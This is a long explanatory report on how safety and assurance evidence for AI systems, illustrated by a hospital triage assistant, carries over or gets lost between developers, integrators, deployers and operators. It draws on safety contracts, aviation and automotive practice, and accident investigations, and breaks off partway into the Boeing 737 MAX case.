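# What happens to assurance evidence as AI systems pass from developers to deployers and operators

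## Who passes what evidence to whom

Assurance evidence is the test results, analyses, reviews and operating records that people offer as grounds for trusting a system in a stated use. For an AI system, much of it comes from the company that built the model. The organisations that later buy, adapt or supervise the system rarely repeat the company's tests. Almost none of them could rebuild one of the largest models to check it, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They therefore rely on the evidence the builder passes on. A handoff is the point at which one organisation or person starts relying on evidence that another produced. Evidence can get lost there without anyone noticing, and it can become unclear who has to prove that the system is safe, or who was at fault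 when it was not.

### From the model to the nurse

For example, a hospital emergency department might use an AI triage assistant. A nurse types in a patient's symptoms and vital signs, and the assistant suggests how urgently a doctor should see the patient. The developer, a large AI company, builds a general-purpose model, one that can handle many kinds of task, and runs the first tests on it. The integrator, which EU law calls a downstream provider, is the software firm that builds the model into the triage product. The hospital that buys the assistant and puts it to use is the deployer, and the nurse is the operator.

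Regulators are outside this chain, and each sees only part of it. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) gives a British example similar to the triage assistant. A firm buys a voice recognition model from another company, builds it into a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer, and sells the tool to an NHS hospital. The medicines regulator assesses the tool's safety, the Care Quality Commission inspects the hospital's care, and the data protection regulator can ask for the documents on the models inside the tool.

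Real chains are more complicated than this. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that summarises doctors' visits. One company supplies the language model, a second fine-tunes it (trains it further on specialised data), and two unrelated hospitals provide the patient records for that training. A hospital can therefore both supply data for a system and use it. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) sorts companies into suppliers of inputs, builders and operators of AI systems, and users, but warns that these groups are not rigid and can overlap. If the hospital retrains the triage assistant on its own records, it also becomes a developer, and nobody upstream has tested the retrained version.

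When several parties divide the work, they also divide responsibility. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) placed primary responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governance bodies, but they also rated deployers and users as moderately to highly responsible for many risks. This overlap can add layers of protection, but it can also lead each party to assume that another one checked.

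### What passes down and what should come back

In the triage example, documents and training move towards the nurse, and experience ought to move the other way.

| Handoff | What passes down | What should come back |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to software firm | Test reports, model card or system card, terms of use | Faults in the product, the firm's own test results, changes the firm made to the model |
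| Software firm to hospital | Product test reports, instructions for use, contract | Incidents, results of local tests, new uses or new groups of patients |
| Hospital to nurse | Training, local rules on when to follow the assistant | Advice that looked wrong, cases where the nurse overrode it |

A model card is a short document giving a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer report by the developer on the tests and safeguards of a released model or product. Regulators receive some of these documents, along with incident reports, and send back approvals and warnings.

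The case for sending evidence back to the developer is that the developer knows how the model did in tests, but only the hospital knows what happened to patients. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, sets out the norm that developers tell deployers which uses they intended, and deployers tell developers how they refined the system and what effects it had. As Brown points out, the supplier is often best placed to fix a problem that a deployer finds. One hospital may see a single missed heart attack in a year and put it down to bad luck, but a software firm that received similar reports from forty hospitals could look for what the cases had in common.

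Little of this seems to happen. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports, citing other sources, that fewer than half of organisations monitor their AI systems in production for accuracy, drift and misuse, and that among small firms the share is 9%. Of the AI-based tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, only 9% include a plan for surveillance after deployment. A tool without a plan may still be monitored, but a hospital that buys one cannot count on anyone collecting its reports. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), even leading firms with formal safety frameworks often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documentation. A nurse's complaint could therefore reach the developer without leading to any change in the model card.

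### The parts of a safety case

A test result can support a decision only if an argument connects the two. Safety engineers set out that argument in a safety case, also called an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear engineering used safety cases before AI developers became interested in them. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, summarizes the method as a precise claim, evidence, and an argument linking the two. The argument rests on assumptions, which cause many of the problems at handoffs.

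Here is a claim about the triage assistant, with invented numbers. When trained nurses use version 3 of the assistant in this hospital's adult emergency department, it rates no more than 1 in 100 emergency patients as less urgent than they are.

The claim names the version, the users, the place and the kind of error. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other AI systems that act through a body, recommends about this much detail and adds that the assurance case should list the changes that call for fresh validation. The claim is about emergencies because an overall accuracy score can hide errors on them. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, 60 cases written by clinicians and varied the circumstances to get 960 responses. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American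 Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the tool did well on semi-urgent and urgent cases but rated 52% of true emergencies too low and 65% of non-urgent cases too high. A buyer who tested the tool mostly on semi-urgent and urgent cases would have seen a good score.

Suppose the software firm ran its assistant on past records from three other hospitals. It underrated 2 of the 800 emergencies in those records, a rate of 0.25%. Luck could play a part in so low a count, but if the true rate were above 0.8%, a result this good would turn up less than one time in twenty. The claim of 1 in 100 therefore stands for patients and nurses like the ones behind those records. Applying it to this hospital means assuming that its patients resemble those at the other three, and that its nurses will type in the same information that the records contained.

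The software firm cannot check either point. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, following conventions such as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Adelard, which makes software for these diagrams, describes an assumption as a proposition that the argument leaves unsupported, sometimes because another party has to settle it. An assumption of use is a condition that must hold in the new setting for the supplier's evidence to apply, so in effect the hospital has to make sure that it holds. If the firm never writes the assumption down, the hospital does not know that it has to do this. One way to write it down is a safety contract, which states that a component guarantees a property as long as listed assumptions hold.

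More evidence does not always help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling results without checking whether they are independent. If the developer and the software firm both tested on the same published cases, two good results provide little more evidence than one.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) treats the safety case as a process that runs through a system's whole life, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes it as a shared understanding of how to manage safety, with the document as only one part. At a handoff, however, the recipient usually gets only the document. Several leading developers of general-purpose models now refer to safety cases in their risk frameworks, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update calls adoption limited and the method's suitability for such models contested. One reason is that a safety case is defined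 for a given use in a given setting, and the developer of a general-purpose model does not know that its model will end up in an emergency department.

### Four ways evidence fails to carry over

Evidence can fail to carry over in four ways: someone leaves it out, it does not fit the new setting, a change makes it out of date, or the recipient misreads it or never uses it.

If the developer's tests showed that the model does worse on very old patients, but the model card gave only an average score, the software firm and the hospital would have no reason to look for the problem. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but leave much of this undisclosed. The OECD accepts commercial confidentiality as a legitimate barrier to some disclosure. In other cases, the sender doesn't have the information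 either. Hopkins and colleagues note that a company generally knows its direct suppliers but may be unaware of links between companies further up the supply chain. If the hospital records the firm used to test its assistant were already in the model's training data, the good score would partly reflect memorization, and the firm might have no way of telling.

A chain of companies can lose information even when everyone shares what they have. Hopkins and colleagues studied this for explanations, meaning accounts of which inputs pushed a decision up or down. Each company in their set-up can probe only its own component, so the last company has to multiply its own explanation by the ones it receives, and every explanation contains some estimation error. They proved that after d companies in a row the expected squared error can reach C^(d−1) times the error at the start of the chain, plus whatever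 the later companies added. C is a constant that depends on the components, and when it is above 1 this bound grows exponentially with d. In their simulations with small neural networks, the combined explanation moved further from the one computed with access to the whole system as the chain got longer or wider. The formula does not transfer to the triage assistant's paperwork, because a test report is not a mathematical explanation and the simulations used synthetic data, but errors might compound there in a similar way.

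Evidence can also be complete and honest but come from conditions unlike those where the system will be used. The software firm tested on full notes from city hospitals, but this hospital serves a farming district with older patients, and its nurses type only a few words between arrivals. The effect of such differences can be partly measured. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put 200 radiology questions to 34 language models under six set-ups. They counted high-risk errors, meaning wrong answers that could plausibly lead to clinical harm if someone acted on them. The models made such errors 12.0% of the time on average when given only the question, and 2.6% when also given a short explanation from clinicians who knew the correct answer. The rate was 9.6% when software supplied passages retrieved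 from a radiology reference site, which is closer to a real product.

Overall, the set-up accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family for 8%. The 45% probably overstates how much the set-up matters in practice, because two of the six set-ups used the clinicians' explanations, a best case that no hospital could arrange. More worrying for a buyer, when Wind and colleagues replaced simple retrieval with a multi-step version, the rate of confident, dangerous mistakes rose from 5.7% to 8.0%, even though average accuracy also rose, from 76.0% to 78.1%. An integrator could make that change, report the better accuracy truthfully, and sell a more dangerous product. These were multiple-choice questions in one specialty, so the figures are weak evidence about triage itself, but they do suggest that a developer's score applies only to the set-up in which the developer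 obtained it.

When the developer replaces the model behind its online service, the assistant looks the same to the nurse, but the software firm's results from testing it on 800 emergencies are for a model no longer in use. Two teams inside a single company could sort this out between them, but Hopkins and colleagues observe that across companies, the downstream firm may be unable to reverse the effects of an upstream change. The software firm can also make its own results out of date, for instance by retraining the assistant to sound kinder. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so re-running the old tests would not have caught the problem.

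Lastly, the right evidence can arrive in full and still go unused or be misread. The instructions may state that the assistant needs a blood pressure reading, but the purchasing office files them and the nurse's training covers only how to log in. Or the screen may show "88% confident" and the nurse reads it as the probability that the advice is right. Wind and colleagues measured confidence as the consistency of a model's answer over repeated tries. When the models had only the question, confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk wrong ones, a gap that would be hard for a busy nurse to act on. An auditor who checked only the paperwork would miss this kind of failure because every document would be in place.

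### Proof before use and proof after harm

Whoever bears the burden of proof must establish a claim, and failure to do so counts against them. Before the assistant is used, the burden generally falls on those who want to sell or deploy it, where the law imposes one. If they cannot show that the assistant is safe enough, it cannot be used in the emergency department. After an injury, the patient usually has to show that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the injury. This can be difficult when, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility and the full record of how they managed the risks is not public.

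## How a safety argument can be divided between organisations

No company in the triage example could write the whole safety case alone. The software firm cannot inspect how the developer trained the model, and the developer has never seen the hospital. Engineers who build factories, ships, cars and aircraft have the same problem. Some divide the safety case into modules, one for each component, and join the modules with safety contracts. This makes it much clearer who has to check what, but it does less to ensure that anyone has thought of everything that needs checking. That is a particular weakness when one component is a general-purpose AI model.

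### The form of a contract

Hodge, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context*, write every contract in the same form: if a condition holds, the component provides a property with a stated confidence. In their example, if the temperature is above −20°C, a pressure sensor gives the air pressure to within 0.1%, with 99% confidence. The supplier supports this with test results and records of sensors already in use. It includes the temperature condition because it knows that the sensor performs worse in severe cold. A buyer who wants to put the sensor in a freezer at −30°C can see that the contract doesn't cover that use, although the sensor might still work.

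Hodge and colleagues applied the idea to driverless vehicles that carry parts around a factory and must stop before they enter a danger zone. They located the vehicles with commercial radio tags, which reportedly give a position to within 30 cm 98% of the time, so they put the stop line 30 cm before the zone. The maker of the tags can vouch for their accuracy but cannot say how fast a vehicle brakes or who might be standing in the zone, so the integrator has to identify the hazards of the whole operation. The integrator also has to decide how to handle the other 2% of positions and the reported loss of accuracy when something blocks the signal.

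### Where each assumption goes

An integrator can deal with a supplier's assumption by showing that another component guarantees it, or by passing it on to whoever controls whether it holds. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) gives the example of a self-navigating ferry. The ferry's motion planner, the software that decides where to go next, guarantees that the next position will keep the ferry safe, provided four assumptions hold.

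| The motion planner assumes that | Who guarantees it |
|---|---|
| someone has set a valid route and a safe minimum distance | the ferry's deployer |
| it receives data on all obstacles | the component that watches the surroundings |
| it receives data on the ferry's own position and movement | the component that watches the surroundings |
| the ferry goes where the planner directs it | the positioning system |

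The component that watches the surroundings depends on its own assumption about what the obstacles in that location are like and how they behave. Nothing on board can guarantee that kayakers will behave as expected, so this becomes an assumption of the ferry as a whole, and the deployer has to check it for each harbour.

McGeorge and Glomsrud then examine contracts and links separately. For a contract, they ask whether the guarantee could fail even if all the assumptions were true. For a link, they ask whether one party's guarantee could be true while the assumption that relies on it is false. Suppose one component reports obstacles twice a second, as promised, but the planner's designers assumed ten reports a second. The ferry could then hit something even if both suppliers presented good evidence.

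*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) gives each link its own argument. Its example, a system with three components, needs four arguments about the system and its parts and another four about the links. The extra arguments save work when a supplier replaces a component. If the new component's guarantee still satisfies the assumption that relies on it, the integrator revises the argument for that link and can leave the system's argument unchanged.

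Some assumptions in a safety argument are the operator's responsibility. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. It works only if body heat shows through the worker's clothes, which no other component can ensure, so the workplace may have to restrict what people wear. The supplier can then make a claim about the camera, the manufacturer about the machine's intended use, and the operator about its actual use. All three claims depend on somebody telling the workers why the rule exists, because a worker who doesn't know may put on a thicker coat in cold weather.

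### Car parts and aircraft software

The car industry has a version of this for parts that suppliers develop without a particular vehicle in mind. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. As *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, explains, a carmaker normally starts with a function of the vehicle, works out how it could cause harm, and derives safety requirements for each part. A supplier of general-purpose chips has no vehicle to start from, so it assumes what the requirements and the surrounding design will be and develops the chip to fit. The carmaker must later establish whether those assumptions are valid for its vehicle.

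According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), from a certification company, the supplier's package contains:

- the assumptions of use, such as timing limits and the safety mechanisms that the vehicle must have
- the assumptions about the environment, such as interfaces and electrical limits
- the safety requirements that the supplier worked to
- analyses of how the part could fail
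- evidence that the part meets its requirements in the assumed setting
- a safety manual.

The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, describes the safety manual as the document that sets out the constraints on using a part and the work needed to integrate it. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip maker Microchip, adds that all assumptions of use need to be verified.

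Šljivo and colleagues complain that the standard's first edition lists the information an integrator needs but gives no guidance on how to capture the assumptions or check them. They suggest that suppliers separate strong contracts, which must hold in every system that uses the part, from weak contracts, which hold only in some. For example, the accuracy of software that positions a lifting arm may depend on the machine the arm belongs to. Separating the contracts would let a carmaker or machine builder see which ones apply to its own product.

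Aviation has stricter rules about what counts as finished. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, issued its guidance *Reusable Software Components* (AC 20-148) in 2004 and still lists it as active. It covers software, such as an operating system, that several aircraft systems might use. Before 2004, the FAA had no procedure for suppliers to carry accepted evidence directly from one project to the next across company boundaries. The guidance is voluntary, but a supplier that follows it must address each objective of DO-178B, the standard for airborne software, by stating its assumptions, saying what work remains for the integrator, and asking for full, partial or no credit.

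Full credit means that the supplier's evidence meets the objective completely. If the integrator has to do anything more, the credit is partial, even if the supplier specified exactly what to do. If an assumption is false, the integrator gets no credit for that objective. These rules prevent a common vagueness, in which a supplier calls its product compliant and mentions the remaining work in an appendix.

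The supplier must hand over the source code and design, descriptions of the interfaces, installation limits, and test procedures and results. It must also provide a short data sheet and a list of unresolved problems, with an analysis of how they could affect safety. To protect its secrets, the supplier can put some of the material in escrow, where the integrator can consult it without receiving a copy, but the regulator must be able to see everything. For the triage assistant, the equivalent would be for the developer to tell the software firm about every known fault in its model and let regulators inspect the rest.

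The integrator has to confirm that the supplier's assumptions hold, check whether any unresolved problem affects its own system, and run the tests only it can run, such as timing checks on the real hardware and flight tests. It reports problems that arise in service to both the supplier and the regulator, and the supplier keeps a list of everyone who uses the component. The supplier can therefore learn from how the component performs in use, which is not possible in many AI supply chains because they lack such a reporting route.

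The FAA accepts a component only after certifying a real product that contains it, and emphasises in its acceptance letter that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other. Later projects can skip a new review of the supplier's data only if the component is unchanged, stays within the letter's limitations and raises no new concerns. A language model that its developer updates behind an online service would not meet the first condition.

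### Two calculations

A contract can be accurate and still mislead someone who relies on it. Suppose the triage assistant includes a classifier that flags patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software firm reports a sensitivity of 90%, meaning the classifier flags 90% of patients who have sepsis, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the others unflagged. Assume both figures are correct in every hospital. The nurse wants to know the probability that a flagged patient has sepsis, called the positive predictive value, which also depends on how common sepsis is.

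| Out of 1,000 patients | Sepsis in 20% | Sepsis in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 18 |
| False flags | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 180/260, about 69% | 18/116, about 16% |

If the firm tested the classifier on a ward where 20% of patients had sepsis, staff there could reasonably assume that a flagged patient probably had it. In an emergency department where 2% of patients have sepsis, the same flag is wrong about five times in six. The test result still holds there, but staff cannot assume that a flagged patient probably has sepsis. Patients whom the classifier does not flag are less likely to have sepsis in the emergency department than on the ward, at about 0.2% compared with 2.7%.

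The firm could write the prevalence into the contract as a condition, or it could guarantee only the sensitivity and specificity and leave the hospital to calculate the rest. Either way, someone at the hospital has to know roughly how common sepsis is among its patients and realise that the number matters.

The other calculation is about how the parties' confidence combines. Suppose the hospital's safety case needs three claims to be true: the developer's claim about the model, the software firm's claim about the product, and the hospital's own claim about how its nurses use it. Each party is 95% confident in its claim. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If nobody knows how the claims are related, the hospital can count on only 85%, because in the worst case the three 5% chances of being false never overlap and add up to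 15%. In the best case they overlap completely, and the figure is 95%.

When three parties each report 95% confidence in their claim, the confidence that all three claims hold is about 86% if the claims are independent and could be as low as 85% if they are not. Both figures are well below 95%, and overall confidence falls further as claims are added. With twenty claims at 95% each, it is about 36% if they are independent and could be as low as zero if their dependence is unknown. To be sure of 95% overall with three claims, the hospital would need each party to be at least 98.3% confident.

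Dependence is more dangerous when components are supposed to back each other up. If two checks each independently miss 5% of dangerous errors, 0.25% of the errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 5% get past both. Two safety products that run on the same model might well miss the same errors, and a hospital that buys both may not know that they share a model.

### Contracts for machine learning

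An accurate contract for a machine learning component often contains only a weak guarantee. As Adler and Klaes pointed out in 2022, industrial safety standards require a function at the highest safety level to fail no more than about once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, while models for common classification tasks typically misclassified between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases. The rest of the system has to make up the difference. A model's error rate also varies with the circumstances much more than a pressure sensor's does.

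Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, deal with this by giving a component a separate guarantee for each kind of situation. They tried the method on software that detects objects in images from cars. The images contained 24,650 people, of whom the detector found 65.3%. It found 65.0% in clear daylight, 58% on rainy nights, and only 5 people out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. For those foggy conditions, they estimated an expected rate of 25%, with large uncertainty. The estimate is slightly above the raw figure because their method pulls small samples towards a neutral starting value. A carmaker that saw only the overall rate would not know about the poor result in fog. Twenty-two people are too few to measure precisely how badly the detector performs there, but the result gives the supplier good reason to run more tests or exclude fog from the contract.

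A deployer could also recalculate the overall figure for local conditions. If a fifth of the people in a town appeared in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest in clear daylight, the expected rate would fall to 57%. The sepsis example had the same problem, but here the contract contains most of the information needed to solve it.

The method needs a lot of data, however. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 possible situations, so even if the 24,650 people were spread evenly, each situation would have only about 24. The method also counts missing a pedestrian right in front of the car the same as missing one far away. Herd and colleagues tested a single component and left joining several contracts to future work, so the study offers more guidance on writing a good contract than evidence on whether a chain of contracts would work.

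*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) focuses on how to combine evidence about separate components. Its Composable Assurance Framework turns each test result into a machine-readable record of the property tested, the method, the score and the conditions. A cryptographic fingerprint ties the record to the exact file tested, so nobody can unknowingly reuse the record for a changed model. Rules calculate new scores whenever a company combines or updates components, and software blocks any release whose scores break the company's safety policy. The framework could suit companies that update their products every week and cannot rewrite a long safety case each time.

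Zhao's example is a company's chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 95%, and the company adds 2,000 with an accuracy of 80%. The framework uses the weighted average, 92%. That is correct for the collection, but it matches what users experience only if their questions are split 80:20 between the old and new documents. If half of the questions were about the new documents, which is plausible if the company added them to meet demand, the figure would be 87.5%.

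Zhao's rule for two models that vote on an answer has a similar problem. Zhao suggests that a cautious estimate of their joint robustness might be the lower of their two scores, so 0.8 and 0.6 would give 0.6. This rule would be wrong for a chain in which every component has to work. If one component works 80% of the time and the next works 60% of the time, both work between 40% and 60% of the time, so the lower score is the best case. A framework that automates such rules would also automate any mistake in choosing them, and the resulting number would look just as precise. Zhao presents the chatbot as an illustration, accepts that the framework works best with quantifiable evidence, and proposes signed human reviews for the rest.

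Hopkins and colleagues prove that errors in explanations can grow exponentially along a chain of companies, which is a warning for any scheme in which each company passes on a summary of its own component. In their simulations, someone seeking a different decision, such as a rejected job applicant, would have to change more to reverse it when following the explanation assembled along the chain than when following one computed from the whole system. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that regulators keep the chains short or demand more accurate explanations from suppliers as the chains grow. The second option would be difficult for a developer that does not know how many companies will build on its model. The last company could instead probe the upstream models itself, but that can take thousands of queries for each explanation and raise its costs enormously.

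### Whether safety can be divided at all

A more basic objection is that safety belongs to the whole system, so no set of promises about its parts can establish it. This objection is associated with Nancy Leveson, an engineer who developed a way of managing risk by looking at how a system's parts, and the people and organisations around them, control one another. On this view, every component can meet its specification and the combination can still cause an accident. Supporters of contracts accept much of this. Šljivo and colleagues call safety a system property and note that what matters for safety in one system may not matter in another. ISO's (2024) specification on AI in road vehicles also deals with risk at the level of the vehicle.

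*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that evaluations should account for cascades, the effects that build up as components pass their outputs to one another. In its example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier from another company labels all this a mental health crisis, a language model writes a response suited to a crisis, and the passing complaint ends up as a formal report. An audit of the language model would find nothing wrong, because it responded sensibly to the input it received. An audit of the whole application might notice the unnecessary report, but not what caused it.

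The example is invented, and Neumann and Singh do not measure how often such cases occur. It also does not show that contracts are useless. Any realistic contract would allow for the classifier's false alarm, but there was no guarantee covering the whole system, for instance that a person checks before the employer files a report. Their point about AI agents is harder to answer. An agent may choose its tools while it works, so some of the links do not exist when the integrator writes the safety case. The integrator could restrict the agent to approved tools, but this would make it less useful.

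Fine-tuning raises another difficulty because nobody can separate out what the original model contributed to the fine-tuned one. Hopkins and colleagues therefore compare AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup, whereas a pressure sensor is still a recognisable part once installed in a machine. They also found that fine-tuning could undo a fairness property that the original developer had built in, to the detriment of other goals. Contracts therefore seem better suited to a firm that uses a fixed version of a model than to one that retrains it.

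The list of assumptions can also be incomplete. Adler and Klaes describe mobile robots that work in open yards among cyclists and other moving objects. If the engineers do not think of a kind of object, they cannot write an assumption about it, and the robot may make the wrong evasive manoeuvre when it meets one. Herd and colleagues accept that their overall guarantee cannot cover situations that nobody has encountered or imagined. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model, because its developer does not know where it will be used. The developer could never finish a complete list of conditions, and a short list that required "appropriate use" would give the hospital nothing to check.

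McGeorge and Glomsrud reply that they tried to write a single safety case for the ferry's navigation, but it needed too many elements with too many connections between them, and some of the companies involved did not want to show each other the details. They therefore write contracts at several levels, up to the city in which a vehicle operates. For example, they discuss robotaxis that got in the way of emergency services. A contract for the car alone would cover the safety of passengers and nearby road users, and a city-level contract would also require the car to keep out of emergency lanes. To find such hazards, they recommend models from Leveson's own method that show which part controls which, and they use the contracts to assign each hazard to someone.

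This is a good answer to the claim that contracts ignore the whole system, and it suggests how to use contracts with a general-purpose model. The triage firm can start from the ways its own product could harm a patient, write down what it needs from the model to prevent them, and test for that. It does not need to know everything the model's developer assumed, so the list of assumptions is much shorter, although nobody can be sure it is complete. McGeorge and Glomsrud concede that this takes strong knowledge of how the technology works, which comes only from assuring the system in full. Engineers can get that knowledge about a ferry's positioning system, but for a large language model, the triage firm does not have it and the developer has only part of it. The answer is therefore much stronger for the ferry than for the triage assistant.

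### From the diagram to the workplace

Theory can establish that a conclusion follows if certain assumptions hold, but not whether suppliers write their assumptions down or whether a busy integrator checks them a week before launch. The worked examples provide little evidence on either point. Hodge and colleagues built their factory in a laboratory, McGeorge and Glomsrud drew on one ferry project, and Zhao's chatbot is an illustration. Examples like these can show that a motivated team can use a method, but not that ordinary companies would use it or that it prevents accidents.

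A few months after the FAA published its guidance, Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) described companies still weighing the cost of the new approach against uncertain benefits. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) analysed the difficulties of using the automotive version between a carmaker, its direct supplier and a chip maker. The clearest evidence about unchecked assumptions comes from accidents, such as the 1996 loss of the first Ariane 5, a European rocket that reused software from its predecessor.

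## What accident investigations found in spaceflight, aviation and automated driving

The first Ariane 5 took off on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds later. The guidance unit that failed was almost identical to one that had worked on Ariane 4. Lost or unchecked evidence also played a part in later accidents: a fire on a British military aircraft in 2006, two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. Investigators see internal documents and question the people involved, so their reports describe in unusual detail what each organisation knew and what the next one believed.

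### Ariane 5

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, one of them a backup, to measure its position and movement. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to a step where the systems' software converted a number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. On Ariane 4, it stayed within that range during the roughly 40 seconds of flight in which the software calculated it. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number became too large for the 16-bit format.

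The conversion failed about 30 seconds after lift-off. The standby unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit ran the same software and shut down less than a tenth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a turn that the rocket had not made. The standby unit could protect the rocket from a random hardware fault, but not from a mistake that both units shared.

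The engineers had known that conversions like this could fail. They had found seven variables at risk but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They had reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, but for the variable that failed, this was true only of Ariane 4. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the source code did not refer to any justification for leaving the three variables unprotected. Partners at several levels of the contract had made that decision together. They had not meant to hide it, but an outside reviewer would have struggled to find it in so much documentation.

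The calculation helped to align the unit before launch and was not needed in flight. On Ariane 4 it kept running after lift-off so that the team could quickly restart a countdown after a late hold. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

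The supplier had tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 required, but not with the new rocket's countdown and trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the specification. The integrator then simulated complete flights many times, using software models in place of the two real units. It had planned to include the real units, but the project changed the plan in 1992, partly because the units were considered fully qualified already, so the integrator relied on the supplier's tests. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for leaving the units out, but thought it risky to assume that separate tests or earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated them for Ariane 5.

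This is the strongest evidence in any of the four cases. The investigators recovered both units, read their memories, and reproduced the failure by running the software with the real trajectory. This let them conclude with confidence that a realistic test before launch would have exposed the fault. They also recommended that suppliers state every restriction on the use of their equipment, much as a safety contract does. If the supplier had stated the highest value the software could handle, the integrator could have checked the new trajectory against it.

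### Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a surveillance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown for more than 30 years. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had either overflowed during mid-air refuelling or leaked from the fuel system, and probably reached a very hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

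Unlike the Ariane project, the Nimrod had a safety case, which should have dealt with this kind of hazard. BAE Systems, the contractor, carried out its first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

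According to *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The danger of fire from the hot duct was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team accepted the reports without reading them carefully, and QinetiQ supported that decision without having read any of the reports. The project team later assessed the remaining hazards itself and wrongly rated the risk of fire from the duct as tolerable.

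The project team believed that a specialist contractor had completed the analysis and that an independent adviser was satisfied with it. QinetiQ's approval added no evidence. BAE Systems was to blame for what it concealed at the meetings, but a careful reader of its reports could have seen that it had not dealt with many of the hazards. Requiring BAE Systems to hand over more documents would therefore not have helped much unless someone was also required to read them.

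Haddon-Cave also found a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was some evidence of safety, but weaker than it sounds. If a fleet flies 10,000 hours a year for 30 years without a fire of this kind, we can be 95% confident that the rate of such fires is below about 1 in 100,000 flying hours. Civil aviation regulators aim for catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be about 10,000 times rarer than that. Past flights also provide little evidence about the effects of age or of later modifications, such as the Nimrod's ability to refuel in the air, which it did not originally have.

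Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name: five at the ministry, three at BAE Systems and two at QinetiQ, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. The government responded by creating a military aviation authority and changing how it managed airworthiness and its relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

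The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it different engines and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS activated when it should not have on two flights soon after take-off, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019). The FAA then asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives their findings.

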